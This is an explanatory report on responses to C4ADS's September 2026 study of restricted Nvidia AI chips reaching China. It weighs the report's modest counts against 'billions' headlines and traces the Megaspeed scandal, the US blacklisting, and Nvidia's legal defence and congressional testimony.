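# Responses to the September 2026 C4ADS report on restricted Nvidia chips reaching China

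## What C4ADS reported, and where the figure of billions comes from

On 9 September 2026 the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS) published *Covert Compute*, a report on how restricted Nvidia chips still reach China. C4ADS is a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks using public records and trade data. Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI companies use to train and run their models. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful of these chips out of China, to slow Chinese progress in AI and in military uses of AI. C4ADS (2026) mapped three routes that it judges the chips probably take.

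One of those routes involved Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company and a very large buyer of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it was at the centre of a scandal that did not arise from the C4ADS report, and much of what Nvidia, the US government and Congress said and did about chip smuggling that month was a response to that scandal. By 1 December nobody had been charged over Megaspeed.

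C4ADS counted about $15 million in diverted chips. A headline about its report put the trade in the billions, about three hundred times as much. The responses are hard to understand without distinguishing the two figures.

### What the chips do, and what the US restricts

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but machine learning needs the same kind of calculation, and developers now connect thousands of them to train a large model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number used for GPT-4 in 2023 at roughly 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could take millions by 2030. A few dozen GPUs can do useful work in a hospital or laboratory, but they cannot train a model of that class.

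The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, decides who may send such chips where. An exporter applies to BIS for a licence, naming the item, the buyer and the intended use. Depending on the combination, BIS either weighs the individual case or applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a strong reason to agree. C4ADS's July 2026 fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, describes refusal as the default since 2022 for the highest-performance chips bound for China.

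The licence requirement still applies after a chip leaves the United States. A trader in Malaysia who sends an Nvidia H100 on to Shenzhen needs the same US licence as a seller in California. BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers. Its Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may send US-controlled items without a licence, and the agency can tell a company by private letter, which exporters call an "is informed" letter, that a given customer or use requires one.

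According to a US Department of Justice court filing, chips are restricted for China, Hong Kong and Macau if they have a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, or of 1,600 or more together with a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Total processing performance is roughly the number of trillion operations a chip does per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and is meant to cover small chips that a buyer could combine into a large system.

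The list of restricted chips has changed several times. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) dates the first licence requirement to 7 October 2022, when it covered the A100 and its successor, the H100. The 2022 rule also tested how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, with slower links, for the Chinese market. BIS dropped that test in a rule it announced on 17 October 2023, which took effect a month later and covered the A800, the H800 and a gaming card, the RTX 4090. Nvidia then made the H20, which scores about 2,400 with a low density and so falls below both thresholds. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* urged BIS to stop H20 shipments by letter, on the ground that Chinese buyers were putting the chips into supercomputers. Shortly afterwards, in April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had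 told it much the same.

The US then loosened its controls. BIS began to license the H20 in August 2025. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and in January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. By the summer of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*, the US government was taking 25% of the legal sales, and the licences reportedly covered 75,000 units for ten Chinese companies. Legal sales still exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

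| From | Chips that needed a licence for China | What BIS did with applications |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100, H100 | Refused by default |
| November 2023 | Also A800, H800, RTX 4090, and the H200 and Blackwell chips as they came out | Refused by default |
| April 2025 | Also H20 | Began to license the H20 in August 2025 |
| January 2026 | The same chips | Weighed the H200 and weaker chips case by case; Blackwell still excluded |

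An H200 is still a restricted chip unless its export is licensed, and the buyer matters too. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a university with close ties to the Chinese army acquired H200s in October 2026, nine months into the looser regime, although it was on a US export blacklist. The buyer, Northwestern Polytechnical University, paid 874,700 yuan ($123,000) for two chips, according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026).

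Whether a shipment in C4ADS's evidence broke the chip rules depends partly on its date. Shipping A800s to Shanghai was allowed under those rules in the spring of 2023, but a year later it would have broken them unless BIS had licensed it. The Chinese purchasing records that C4ADS searched run to 15 January 2026, the week BIS changed its policy on the H200, so nearly everything in them dates from the years when BIS refused applications by default.

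### The three routes

C4ADS had done similar work in August 2024, when it supported a New York Times investigation. It went through more than 100,000 public procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated Chinese entities, some of them on the Entity List, buying restricted Nvidia chips. In trade records, it also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing such chips from Taiwan and send similar hardware to Beijing. *Covert Compute* uses both kinds of record and adds corporate filings.

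C4ADS used Chinese government purchasing records to trace the route through universities. By its count, Chinese universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted chips between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026, worth 11,942,350 renminbi ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 a chip. The multimillion-dollar contracts covering the chips also included many other products, which makes the chips hard for US regulators to spot. The sellers were often regional resellers with no credentials from Nvidia. C4ADS also says that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

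The July fact sheet names four of these purchases. The clearest is a contract for a communications platform that included four A100s, awarded by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute. The supplier, Unigroup Guoxin, was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090s to control a container terminal remotely, but it had not yet awarded the tender. If those twelve are among the 56, the number under contract falls to 44. A Peking University hospital bought an Nvidia network switch, which is under export control but is not a GPU. For Minzu University, C4ADS lists a facial recognition server with no chip model, and its concern there is surveillance of ethnic minorities.

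Purchasing records also don't show when a chip entered China. An A100 that a university bought in 2025 may have been smuggled in that year, or it may just as well have sat in a reseller's stock since before October 2022, when anyone could ship one. C4ADS treats the purchases as evidence of a working channel into China, which is a fair inference for newer chips but a weaker one for a 2020 chip such as the A100. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* relays a Reuters finding of the same pattern. Four universities bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026, including the Harbin Institute of Technology, which acquired a machine with eight A100s in July 2025. That date falls within the period C4ADS covered, so adding the two counts together could count some purchases twice.

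The Southeast Asian route relies on transshipment, the movement of goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. C4ADS based its account of this route on trade data, which are more direct evidence because they record goods crossing a border. It identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, with a total value of about $13.4 million. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s at the time.

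All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) offers independent support here too. It used export data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, that were bound for two Chinese companies. In one case, A100s went from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Vietnam. Etron Vietnam handled them there, and it shares a name with the Chinese buyer, Suzhou Etron Technologies. The six shipments average about $107,000, which is smaller than C4ADS's but of the same order of magnitude.

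For Megaspeed, C4ADS describes who owns the company instead of listing shipments to China. Citing Bloomberg and The New York Times, it describes Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS itself traced Megaspeed's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, even if its papers name someone else. It concludes that these owners form a web and "may have ties" to the People's Republic of China.

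Ownership matters legally. Since the 2023 rule, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, even if the chips are delivered to Malaysia. During the years in question, a Singapore company with Singapore owners could take delivery in Malaysia or Indonesia without a licence. (BIS closed that gap in November 2026 with a new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, described in *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026).) So if Megaspeed's true parent were a Chinese firm, sales to it might have needed licences all along, but C4ADS wrote only "may" and did not settle the question.

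The $4.6 billion figure comes from customs data. Thairath Online reports that about 136,000 units, more than half of them Blackwell chips, were imported into Malaysia and Indonesia between Megaspeed's founding in 2023 and November 2025. C4ADS starts the period in 2022, and the difference may be because Megaspeed was spun off from a Chinese gaming company, 7Road. The average is almost $34,000 a unit.

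Megaspeed rents out computing power, and its clients include the Chinese company Alibaba. This was legal under the rules at the time, as long as the chips stayed outside China. The US authorities knew of the arrangement, and some politicians disliked it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls this kind of remote access the "path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot get the chips themselves. However, chips in a Malaysian data centre have not gone to China, even if Alibaba uses them remotely.

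Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* recounts that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data-centre capacity seemed to account for, and that US and Singaporean officials were examining whether it had acted as a conduit. This mismatch raised the suspicion that some chips had been diverted. It is a good reason to count the chips, but it does not show how many are missing or where they went.

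### From $15 million to billions

The university purchases ($1.7 million) and the Southeast Asian shipments ($13.4 million) total $15.1 million, about 0.3% of Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in imports.

| Route | Period | What C4ADS counted | Value | Does the count show chips in China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and institutes | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips | $1.7 million | Yes, though not when they arrived |
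| Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments | $13.4 million | Yes, by the declared destination |
| Megaspeed | 2022 to 2025 | All Nvidia imports | $4.6 billion | No |

These findings add up to "billions" of dollars' worth of chips in China only if a large part of Megaspeed's imports ended up there. For the total to reach $1 billion, about 21% of everything Megaspeed imported would have to have gone to China. For $2 billion, the least that "billions" can mean, the share would be 43%. That much may have reached China, but C4ADS does not show that it did, and its summary does not claim to.

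The contrast is just as large in hardware. At the university contracts' price of $30,000 a chip, $13.4 million buys about 440 GPUs, and adding the 56 brings the total to about 500. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, whose founder later started the AI company DeepSeek, had 1,000 GPUs by 2019. It may well be worth stopping 500 A100s and H100s from reaching military-linked laboratories, but that many chips do not threaten the American lead in computing power. A supply of 136,000 units, more than half of them Blackwells, could threaten that lead, so it matters a great deal whether they are where Megaspeed's customers think they are.

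The word "billions" entered the coverage eight days after publication, in the Tom's Hardware article *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) of 17 September. Its headline includes the words "sold to China", and its standfirst reads "Much to the surprise of absolutely no-one." The article is almost certainly about *Covert Compute*. The next day, TweakTown covered a report in *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network* (Connor, 2026), using an image whose file name repeats the Tom's Hardware headline. The TweakTown article gives the routes as universities, Southeast Asian trade and opaque corporate networks, which are the same three that C4ADS lists, in the same order.

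The headline omits two of C4ADS's hedges. C4ADS wrote that restricted chips "likely reach" Chinese users by these routes, and that Megaspeed's owners "may have ties" to China. The headline says that the chips "are sold to China" and puts their value at billions of dollars. TweakTown is more careful with the $4.6 billion figure, which it applies to the importer rather than the smuggled goods, but it still ties that importer to a network "funneling" chips into China, which is more than C4ADS had established.

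C4ADS is partly to blame. Its opening summary states flatly that restricted chips continue to reach China, then lists the "active pathways": university acquisitions, transshipment, and "the corporate ownership structure behind a $4.6B chip importer". An ownership structure is only a reason to suspect that a pathway might exist, unlike a shipment through Vietnam, which is one. Because all three appear in one sentence that ends with a large number, a hurried reader will naturally apply the number to all of them.

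C4ADS argues that its small counts are far too low because it looked at only about six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents name outright. It also argues that finding any such cases in public records suggests that many more do not appear there.

The first reason is true but explains little of the gap. The window was 199 days; at the same rate, four years of university purchases would total about $12 million. The second reason is stronger. A contract for "one AI server" may cover eight H100s and add nothing to the tally, as in the entry for Minzu University. Official data also conceal some buyers' names, which is generally a sign of a sensitive state body. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, which counts sales by Nvidia's Chinese partners to military-linked customers, has a category for these buyers. The third reason, that C4ADS found only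 the visible part of a larger trade, is plausible because smugglers usually hide their sales, but it doesn't indicate how much larger the trade is. For the first two routes alone to reach $2 billion, the true total would have to be more than 130 times what C4ADS found.

The headline may be right about the trade as a whole. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, which at any likely price is worth billions. But that support comes from Epoch AI's evidence, largely indictments and press investigations, rather than from what C4ADS counted.

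### What C4ADS asked for

C4ADS wants sustained coordination between BIS and its partners in the region, meaningful checks on end users after a sale, and companies that treat compliance as a continuing duty. Its complaint is about enforcement, and it does not ask in its summary for a longer list of restricted chips. The July fact sheet makes similar requests but names who should act on each: BIS should hold resellers and other middlemen to stricter verification, chip producers should confirm that their products reach only authorised buyers, and Southeast Asian governments should help to identify Chinese purchases through third parties.

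Coordination between customs officers and BIS is best suited to the transshipment route. Customs officers in Vietnam, India or Malaysia see servers leave for Hong Kong. BIS knows what the chips are and who first bought them, but doesn't see those shipments. Unless they share this information, each has only part of the record that C4ADS pieced together from commercial trade data.

Checks after the sale would help most in the case of Megaspeed, where it is unclear whether the hardware is where it should be. An official could visit the data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and compare the racks with the import records. Checks would be much less effective for the universities, because American officials can inspect a site in China only if the Chinese government agrees, and a laboratory that bought its chips from an unlicensed reseller never promised the exporter anything. Even lawful sales can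 be hard to check. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes two approved buyers whose offices turned out to be empty and whose addresses were unknown.

That leaves the companies, above all Nvidia, which knows its distributors and large customers better than any customs service does. US regulations already require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, as C4ADS acknowledges, and BIS has issued guidance on the warning signs that should make a seller examine a distributor more closely. C4ADS objects that too little happens after the first sale. Nvidia and its critics disagree sharply about how far the company's responsibility extends once a chip has passed through two or three resellers.

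## Who answered the report, and how Megaspeed became a scandal two months later

No government official seems to have publicly answered C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026). General news and web searches for September and October 2026 found no statement about C4ADS or its report from Nvidia, the Commerce Department, members of Congress, Beijing, or the governments of Vietnam, India, Malaysia and Singapore. A search of each party's own archive might still find one, such as a remark at a committee hearing or a reply in the Vietnamese press.

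There is also little sign of press coverage beyond Ferreira's article in Tom's Hardware and the TweakTown piece that followed it. Officials and companies often comment on a report like this because a journalist asks them to, so the limited coverage probably explains part of their silence. If Nvidia commented to anyone, it was most likely to Ferreira, whose article is behind a paywall.

The silence does not show whether the parties agreed with the report or rejected it. In October 2025 The New York Times asked several of the same parties about Megaspeed and got very little in reply. According to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's repost of that investigation, the Commerce Department said it did not comment on active enforcement matters and could neither confirm nor deny that an investigation existed. The White House provided no comment, and Singapore's Ministry of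 Home Affairs declined to comment. Malaysia's trade ministry said only that it had recently strengthened its oversight of AI chip exports and was in regular contact with Washington. The US government later disclosed that it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so at least in 2025, Commerce's refusal to comment did not mean that it thought the allegations were baseless.

Around the time C4ADS published its report, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners, who work with it to comply with US rules. According to Asia Times, he was responding to a New York Times report about the server maker Aivres, not to the C4ADS report.

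### The setting in September

Aivres is the American arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Shortly before C4ADS published, the Times reported that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ended up using the servers. Aivres was not itself on the Entity List, so it could buy the chips freely.

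These exports were worth about 370 times as much as all the diverted chips that C4ADS counted. They were also a different problem, because most of the hardware apparently stayed in Southeast Asia and the sales exploited a gap in the rules, although the Wall Street Journal had reported in November 2025 that some Aivres servers went on to China. But politicians who wanted to complain that week about Nvidia, China and weak controls could cite these exports, a much bigger example than 56 chips in universities.

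The report also came out while the US and China were planning talks on AI for mid-September, according to Asia Times, which cited Reuters. The talks would have been the first official dialogue on the subject in President Trump's second term, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was expected to lead the American side. The agenda included AI-directed cyberattacks, a proposal for AI companies in both countries to share intelligence about threats, and American complaints that Chinese companies were copying US models. A White House official said that no meeting was final. President Xi Jinping was due at the White House on 24 September, fifteen days after the report, and the two leaders were expected to discuss chip export rules and Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia.

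With those meetings ahead, both the administration and Beijing had a reason to say little about chip smuggling. There is some evidence that concern about relations with China affected US policy on Megaspeed. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that when critics asked in November why Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not blacklisted the company, Trump replied that Lutnick was being careful not to upset China. This does not show that anyone in the administration held back a reply to C4ADS, or even considered making one.

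A simpler explanation is that much of the report was already known. C4ADS had published its figures on universities in July. In June, Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, had described a much larger search of the same kind, covering more than 3,800 procurement records of the Chinese military and government. He traced a network of 374 companies involved in buying Nvidia chips for them. The $4.6 billion figure for Megaspeed came from newspapers, and C4ADS described the company as "already under U.S. scrutiny". Only the transshipment data and the tracing of Megaspeed's owners seem to have been new in September.

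Megaspeed had also drawn a response from Congress eleven months before the C4ADS report. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 October 2025, Senator Cotton's office (2025) called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion" and asked who was helping China get around the controls. Cotton was responding to "a recent report on Megaspeed", probably the Times investigation of that month. No senator is publicly known to have written to the Commerce Secretary in response to the C4ADS report.

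### The Megaspeed affair, from 4 November to early December

The first dated step came on 4 November 2026, when three House committee chairs, John Moolenaar (China), Brian Mast (foreign affairs) and Rick Crawford (intelligence), wrote to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. They asked him to reply by 11 November and to attend a closed briefing on 18 November, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline of official documents and press reports.

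Four days later The New York Times reported that senior officials had received a highly classified memo before Trump's trip to China in May. According to several people the Times did not name, the memo warned that Jensen Huang "was in a close relationship with a Chinese spy". The government has not released the memo. The alleged spy was Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department later said it had not concluded whether she was a spy.

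On 9 November the Times reported, again citing unnamed officials, that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the Commerce Department investigators working on Megaspeed and said that a senior Commerce official had given permission. The case later moved to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had acted "strictly by the book". Trump said the same day that the FBI was "looking into" a related matter. He also said he had not heard about the relationship at the time of the May trip, which contradicts the Times's account that Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed him on the way there.

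The story now concerned espionage and possible favours as well as chips. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, after the relationship became public. *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the next day Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for not having blacklisted Megaspeed.

On 16 November, BIS announced its licence requirement for chips going to Singapore and four other countries. That night, the Commerce and Justice Departments gave a rare public account of their Megaspeed investigation. In the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026), they disclosed that Justice was leading a criminal investigation of the company, but they announced no charges.

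Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after he had been out of his job for eleven days. Trump had assured the directors that his return would not threaten national security. Hours later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The reinstatement angered members of both parties. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called it "indefensible, irresponsible and incomprehensible", and Don Bacon, a Republican, said he could not understand why the board wanted Huang back.

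On 1 December, Huang spent 11 hours in a closed interview with the House committees on foreign affairs and on China. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the foreign affairs committee, said afterwards that Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The same day, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate banking committee, sent Lutnick a letter telling him to preserve Commerce's records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro. The Senate seems to have held no hearing on the affair in the first days of December.

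Megaspeed denies breaking any law and says its shipments comply with US and local law. According to the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, the company told the Associated Press on 15 November that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and holds no position there, and that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

According to 黃, the Chinese government denies the allegation that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. That denial does not address where Megaspeed's chips are or the university purchases. The allegation that she was a spy could also be true or false regardless of whether Megaspeed diverted chips.

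### Whether the report caused any of this

C4ADS examined Megaspeed in September and Commerce blacklisted it in November, but it is unclear whether the report influenced the decision. News accounts of the blacklisting rule, the joint statement and the chairmen's letter mention no citation of the report, although a journalist would probably leave out a footnote to a think-tank report. Even a footnote would be weak evidence of influence, because congressional staff and government lawyers often cite a convenient public source for something they already intended to do.

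In their joint statement, the two departments said that Megaspeed had "attracted significant public attention in the last week" and that they wanted to correct inaccurate information. That week began two months after C4ADS published *Covert Compute*, which suggests that something else prompted the statement. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, reads the statement as a rebuttal of reports in The New York Times, Bloomberg and the Financial Times that officials had stalled the case. The departments also say the investigation began with Commerce's own monitoring in 2024, at least twenty months before *Covert Compute*. That claim is self-serving, but C4ADS agrees that the US government was already looking at the company.

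BIS justified the blacklisting by citing a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Evidence for that could have come from C4ADS, Bloomberg, The New York Times or the government's own investigators. The pressure on Commerce in the days before the decision is much better documented than the source of the evidence. Bessent had blamed Lutnick on television, and Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill requiring Commerce to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days.

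The licence requirement of 16 November is a better test of whether BIS relied on C4ADS's evidence, because it names countries. C4ADS traced shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but only Malaysia is on the BIS list. If BIS had been working from that evidence, Vietnam and India should have been obvious candidates. BIS was mainly trying to stop Chinese developers from using chips remotely in foreign data centres, as *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* explains, and it presented the rule as a "logical extension" of its existing controls on Chinese companies. Transshipment, the subject of C4ADS's best evidence, was at most a secondary concern.

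Most of what happened in November also had a history that began before the report:

| Later development | What was already under way before 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huang's resignation, 12 November | Officials had circulated a classified memo about him before the May trip, according to The New York Times |
| Licence rule for five countries, 16 November | The House had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to control remote access to chips; BIS had issued guidance in May on foreign companies with Chinese parents |
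| Blacklisting of Megaspeed, 23 November | Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024; Senator Cotton had written to Lutnick in October 2025 |
| Congress's push to pass the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, by the end of the year | The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill in March |

These proposals and investigations had been moving slowly or not at all until the scandal sped them up. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* describes the chip bills as "propelled by the Nvidia scandal". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, likewise begins its account of where US controls might go with the month's "intelligence leaks, scandal, and power struggle". C4ADS had argued for stricter enforcement eight weeks before the scandal, and there is no sign that the government changed anything in response during those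 weeks.

The reason for the chairmen's letter of 4 November is less clear. They sent it eight weeks after the C4ADS report and four days before the first of the Times's November stories, so those stories cannot have prompted it. Moolenaar's committee follows chip smuggling closely, and its staff may well have read *Covert Compute*. But the chairman of the intelligence committee also signed the letter, and the three men wanted to question Huang behind closed doors about risks to national security. That suggests they had heard something about the classified allegations, since a report built from public records gives little reason for a secret briefing. The report and the allegations may both have influenced them. If C4ADS influenced any official step that autumn, it was most likely this letter, but no public evidence shows that it did.

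C4ADS deserves credit for documenting 50 shipments, with their countries and values, and for raising the question of Megaspeed's ownership two months before most people had heard of the company. Congress or prosecutors may yet use this evidence. But the blacklisting, the licence rule and the change in Nvidia's leadership would very probably have happened without it, and C4ADS had not asked for any of them in its summary.

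## Nvidia's answer: it obeyed the law and was never told to stop

Nvidia has not publicly answered C4ADS, but by December 2026 it had said a good deal about Megaspeed, the importer whose owners C4ADS tried to trace. Jensen Huang made the company's most careful statement in remarks prepared for his House interview on 1 December, which Gioino quotes. Huang said he believed Nvidia had complied with all applicable export control and national security laws. He also said that it had sold no restricted chips to customers it "believed" were sending them on to China or would do so, and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

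Nvidia's defence is stronger than the tone of the hearings suggests. Until November 2026, suppliers needed no licence to ship to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia unless Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, could have stopped the sales earlier with an Entity List entry or an "is informed" letter, but Nvidia says it never received a letter about Megaspeed, and BIS did not list Megaspeed until 23 November. The department did not block the sales earlier even though it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to the company.

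Nvidia also says it stopped before anyone forced it to. A spokesperson told the Financial Times in November that the company had voluntarily put Megaspeed on its own block list in June 2025, which would be 17 months before the blacklisting.

Representative Gregory Meeks, one of Huang's sharper questioners, lends some support to Nvidia's claim that it was never told to stop. In *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026), he asks why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its national security concerns, which assumes that it didn't. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia is a witness in the Justice Department's smuggling investigations, although a witness can later become a defendant.

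Nobody outside Nvidia and the government can yet confirm that there was no letter. Senator Tim Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every "is informed" letter since 1 January 2025. The list would show whether one was sent in 2025 or 2026, but it would not cover 2024, the year the investigation began.

### What the law counts as knowledge

Even if there was no letter, Nvidia could still have broken the law. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, forbid anyone to sell, ship or service an item "with knowledge" that someone has violated the rules with it or is about to. A shipment to Malaysia that needs no licence is therefore illegal if the seller knows that the buyer will send the chips on to China without one.

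The prohibition matters even when Nvidia never deals with the final user. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell machines containing them to data-centre companies. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave his own sworn interview to the House committees on 2 December. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026), he acknowledged that Nvidia must not ship to a manufacturer it knows will supply a cloud company that is diverting chips.

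The regulations define "knowledge" to include both certainty about a fact and an "awareness of a high probability" that the fact exists or will come about. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. The same definition covers "reason to know". So Commerce would not need direct proof of knowledge, such as an email in which an Nvidia salesman wrote that Megaspeed was smuggling.

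Under BIS guidance for exporters, if nothing about an order looks wrong, the seller can generally accept what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. If there is a red flag, such as a buyer with no plausible use for the goods, the seller must ask questions, and must hold the order if the answers don't resolve the doubt. The seller also must not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff not to discuss where the goods are going.

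Criminal cases, which carry a maximum sentence of 20 years, are harder to prove. Prosecutors must show that the defendant violated the rules wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. They can use wilful blindness to prove that the defendant knew a particular fact. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness or recklessness is not enough.

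Civil penalties are easier to impose, since an exporter who ships without a required licence is generally liable even for an honest mistake. This is where C4ADS's work on Megaspeed's owners could hurt: if the ultimate parent turns out to be Chinese, good faith would reduce the exporter's penalty for unlicensed sales without removing the liability. (The exporter may often have been a server maker rather than Nvidia.)

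Jensen Huang said that Nvidia sold to no customer it *believed* was diverting chips, which is narrower than the legal test. A company can be aware of a high probability of diversion without believing it is happening, especially if it has chosen not to look. The information Nvidia's staff had is therefore important, and Inquisitr's account of Teter's testimony describes some of it. Nvidia was aware that Commerce had checked Megaspeed's shipments in late 2024. In the spring or summer of 2025, a senior executive, Raymond Teh, told Teter about a meeting on a Singapore government investigation into Alice Huang, then one of Megaspeed's top executives. Jensen Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed had attended that meeting.

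None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Officials also check shipments to innocent companies, and investigators ask suppliers for records to find out whether anything is wrong. But a records request and a foreign investigation came within a few months of each other, which makes it hard to claim there were no red flags. Nvidia's defence for the period from about mid-2025 therefore depends on what it did next and how quickly.

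### June or October 2025

Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, has cast doubt on the June date. He testified that he ordered the block in October 2025, after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect its Malaysian sites properly. He recalled Megaspeed saying that Nvidia's staff could not open crates because the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection.

The Commerce and Justice Departments had also given June as the date. Teter said that Nvidia had not told them so and suggested that they might have read it in the press. If they did, the information may have come from Nvidia, since the company's spokesperson gave the same month to the Financial Times. Both dates could conceivably be right, because Teter was "only sure" about October, which would be consistent with an earlier block that he did not order or had forgotten.

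If Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in October, it still acted 13 months before the government did, and cutting off a customer for refusing an inspection is in line with the BIS guidance. But the October date makes the block look less spontaneous, because the New York Times investigation of Megaspeed and Senator Cotton's letter to the Commerce Secretary came the same month. It also means that Nvidia may have kept supplying Megaspeed for about five months after the request for sales records in May, knowing that investigators were asking about the company.

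The key figure is how much went to Megaspeed in those months. Huang testified that Megaspeed was a small customer by the time of the block, which would limit the damage. A monthly breakdown of the customs data on Megaspeed, which run to November 2025, would help, although machines arriving in August could contain chips that Nvidia had sold to a server maker in March.

Teter was also more guarded than Huang about whether Megaspeed diverted anything. He said Nvidia's team had not physically verified every GPU there and could not rule out diversion that was small in scale or that happened later. Even one per cent of the 136,000 units that Megaspeed reportedly imported would be 1,360, well over twice the roughly 500 chips that C4ADS's figures imply for the other two routes together.

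### What Huang said under oath

The chairmen and senior Democrats of both committees questioned Huang on 1 December. By that night the two parties had published different accounts of his answer about smuggling.

According to Meeks, Huang conceded in his sworn answers that smugglers had got some of Nvidia's chips into China, which was a change from his earlier denials. *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, says in a heading that he "finally admits" it, but the text below describes a weaker statement. According to that text, Huang said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, and he called it a "complex problem". Asked repeatedly whether he stood by his earlier denials, he would not answer and pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures.

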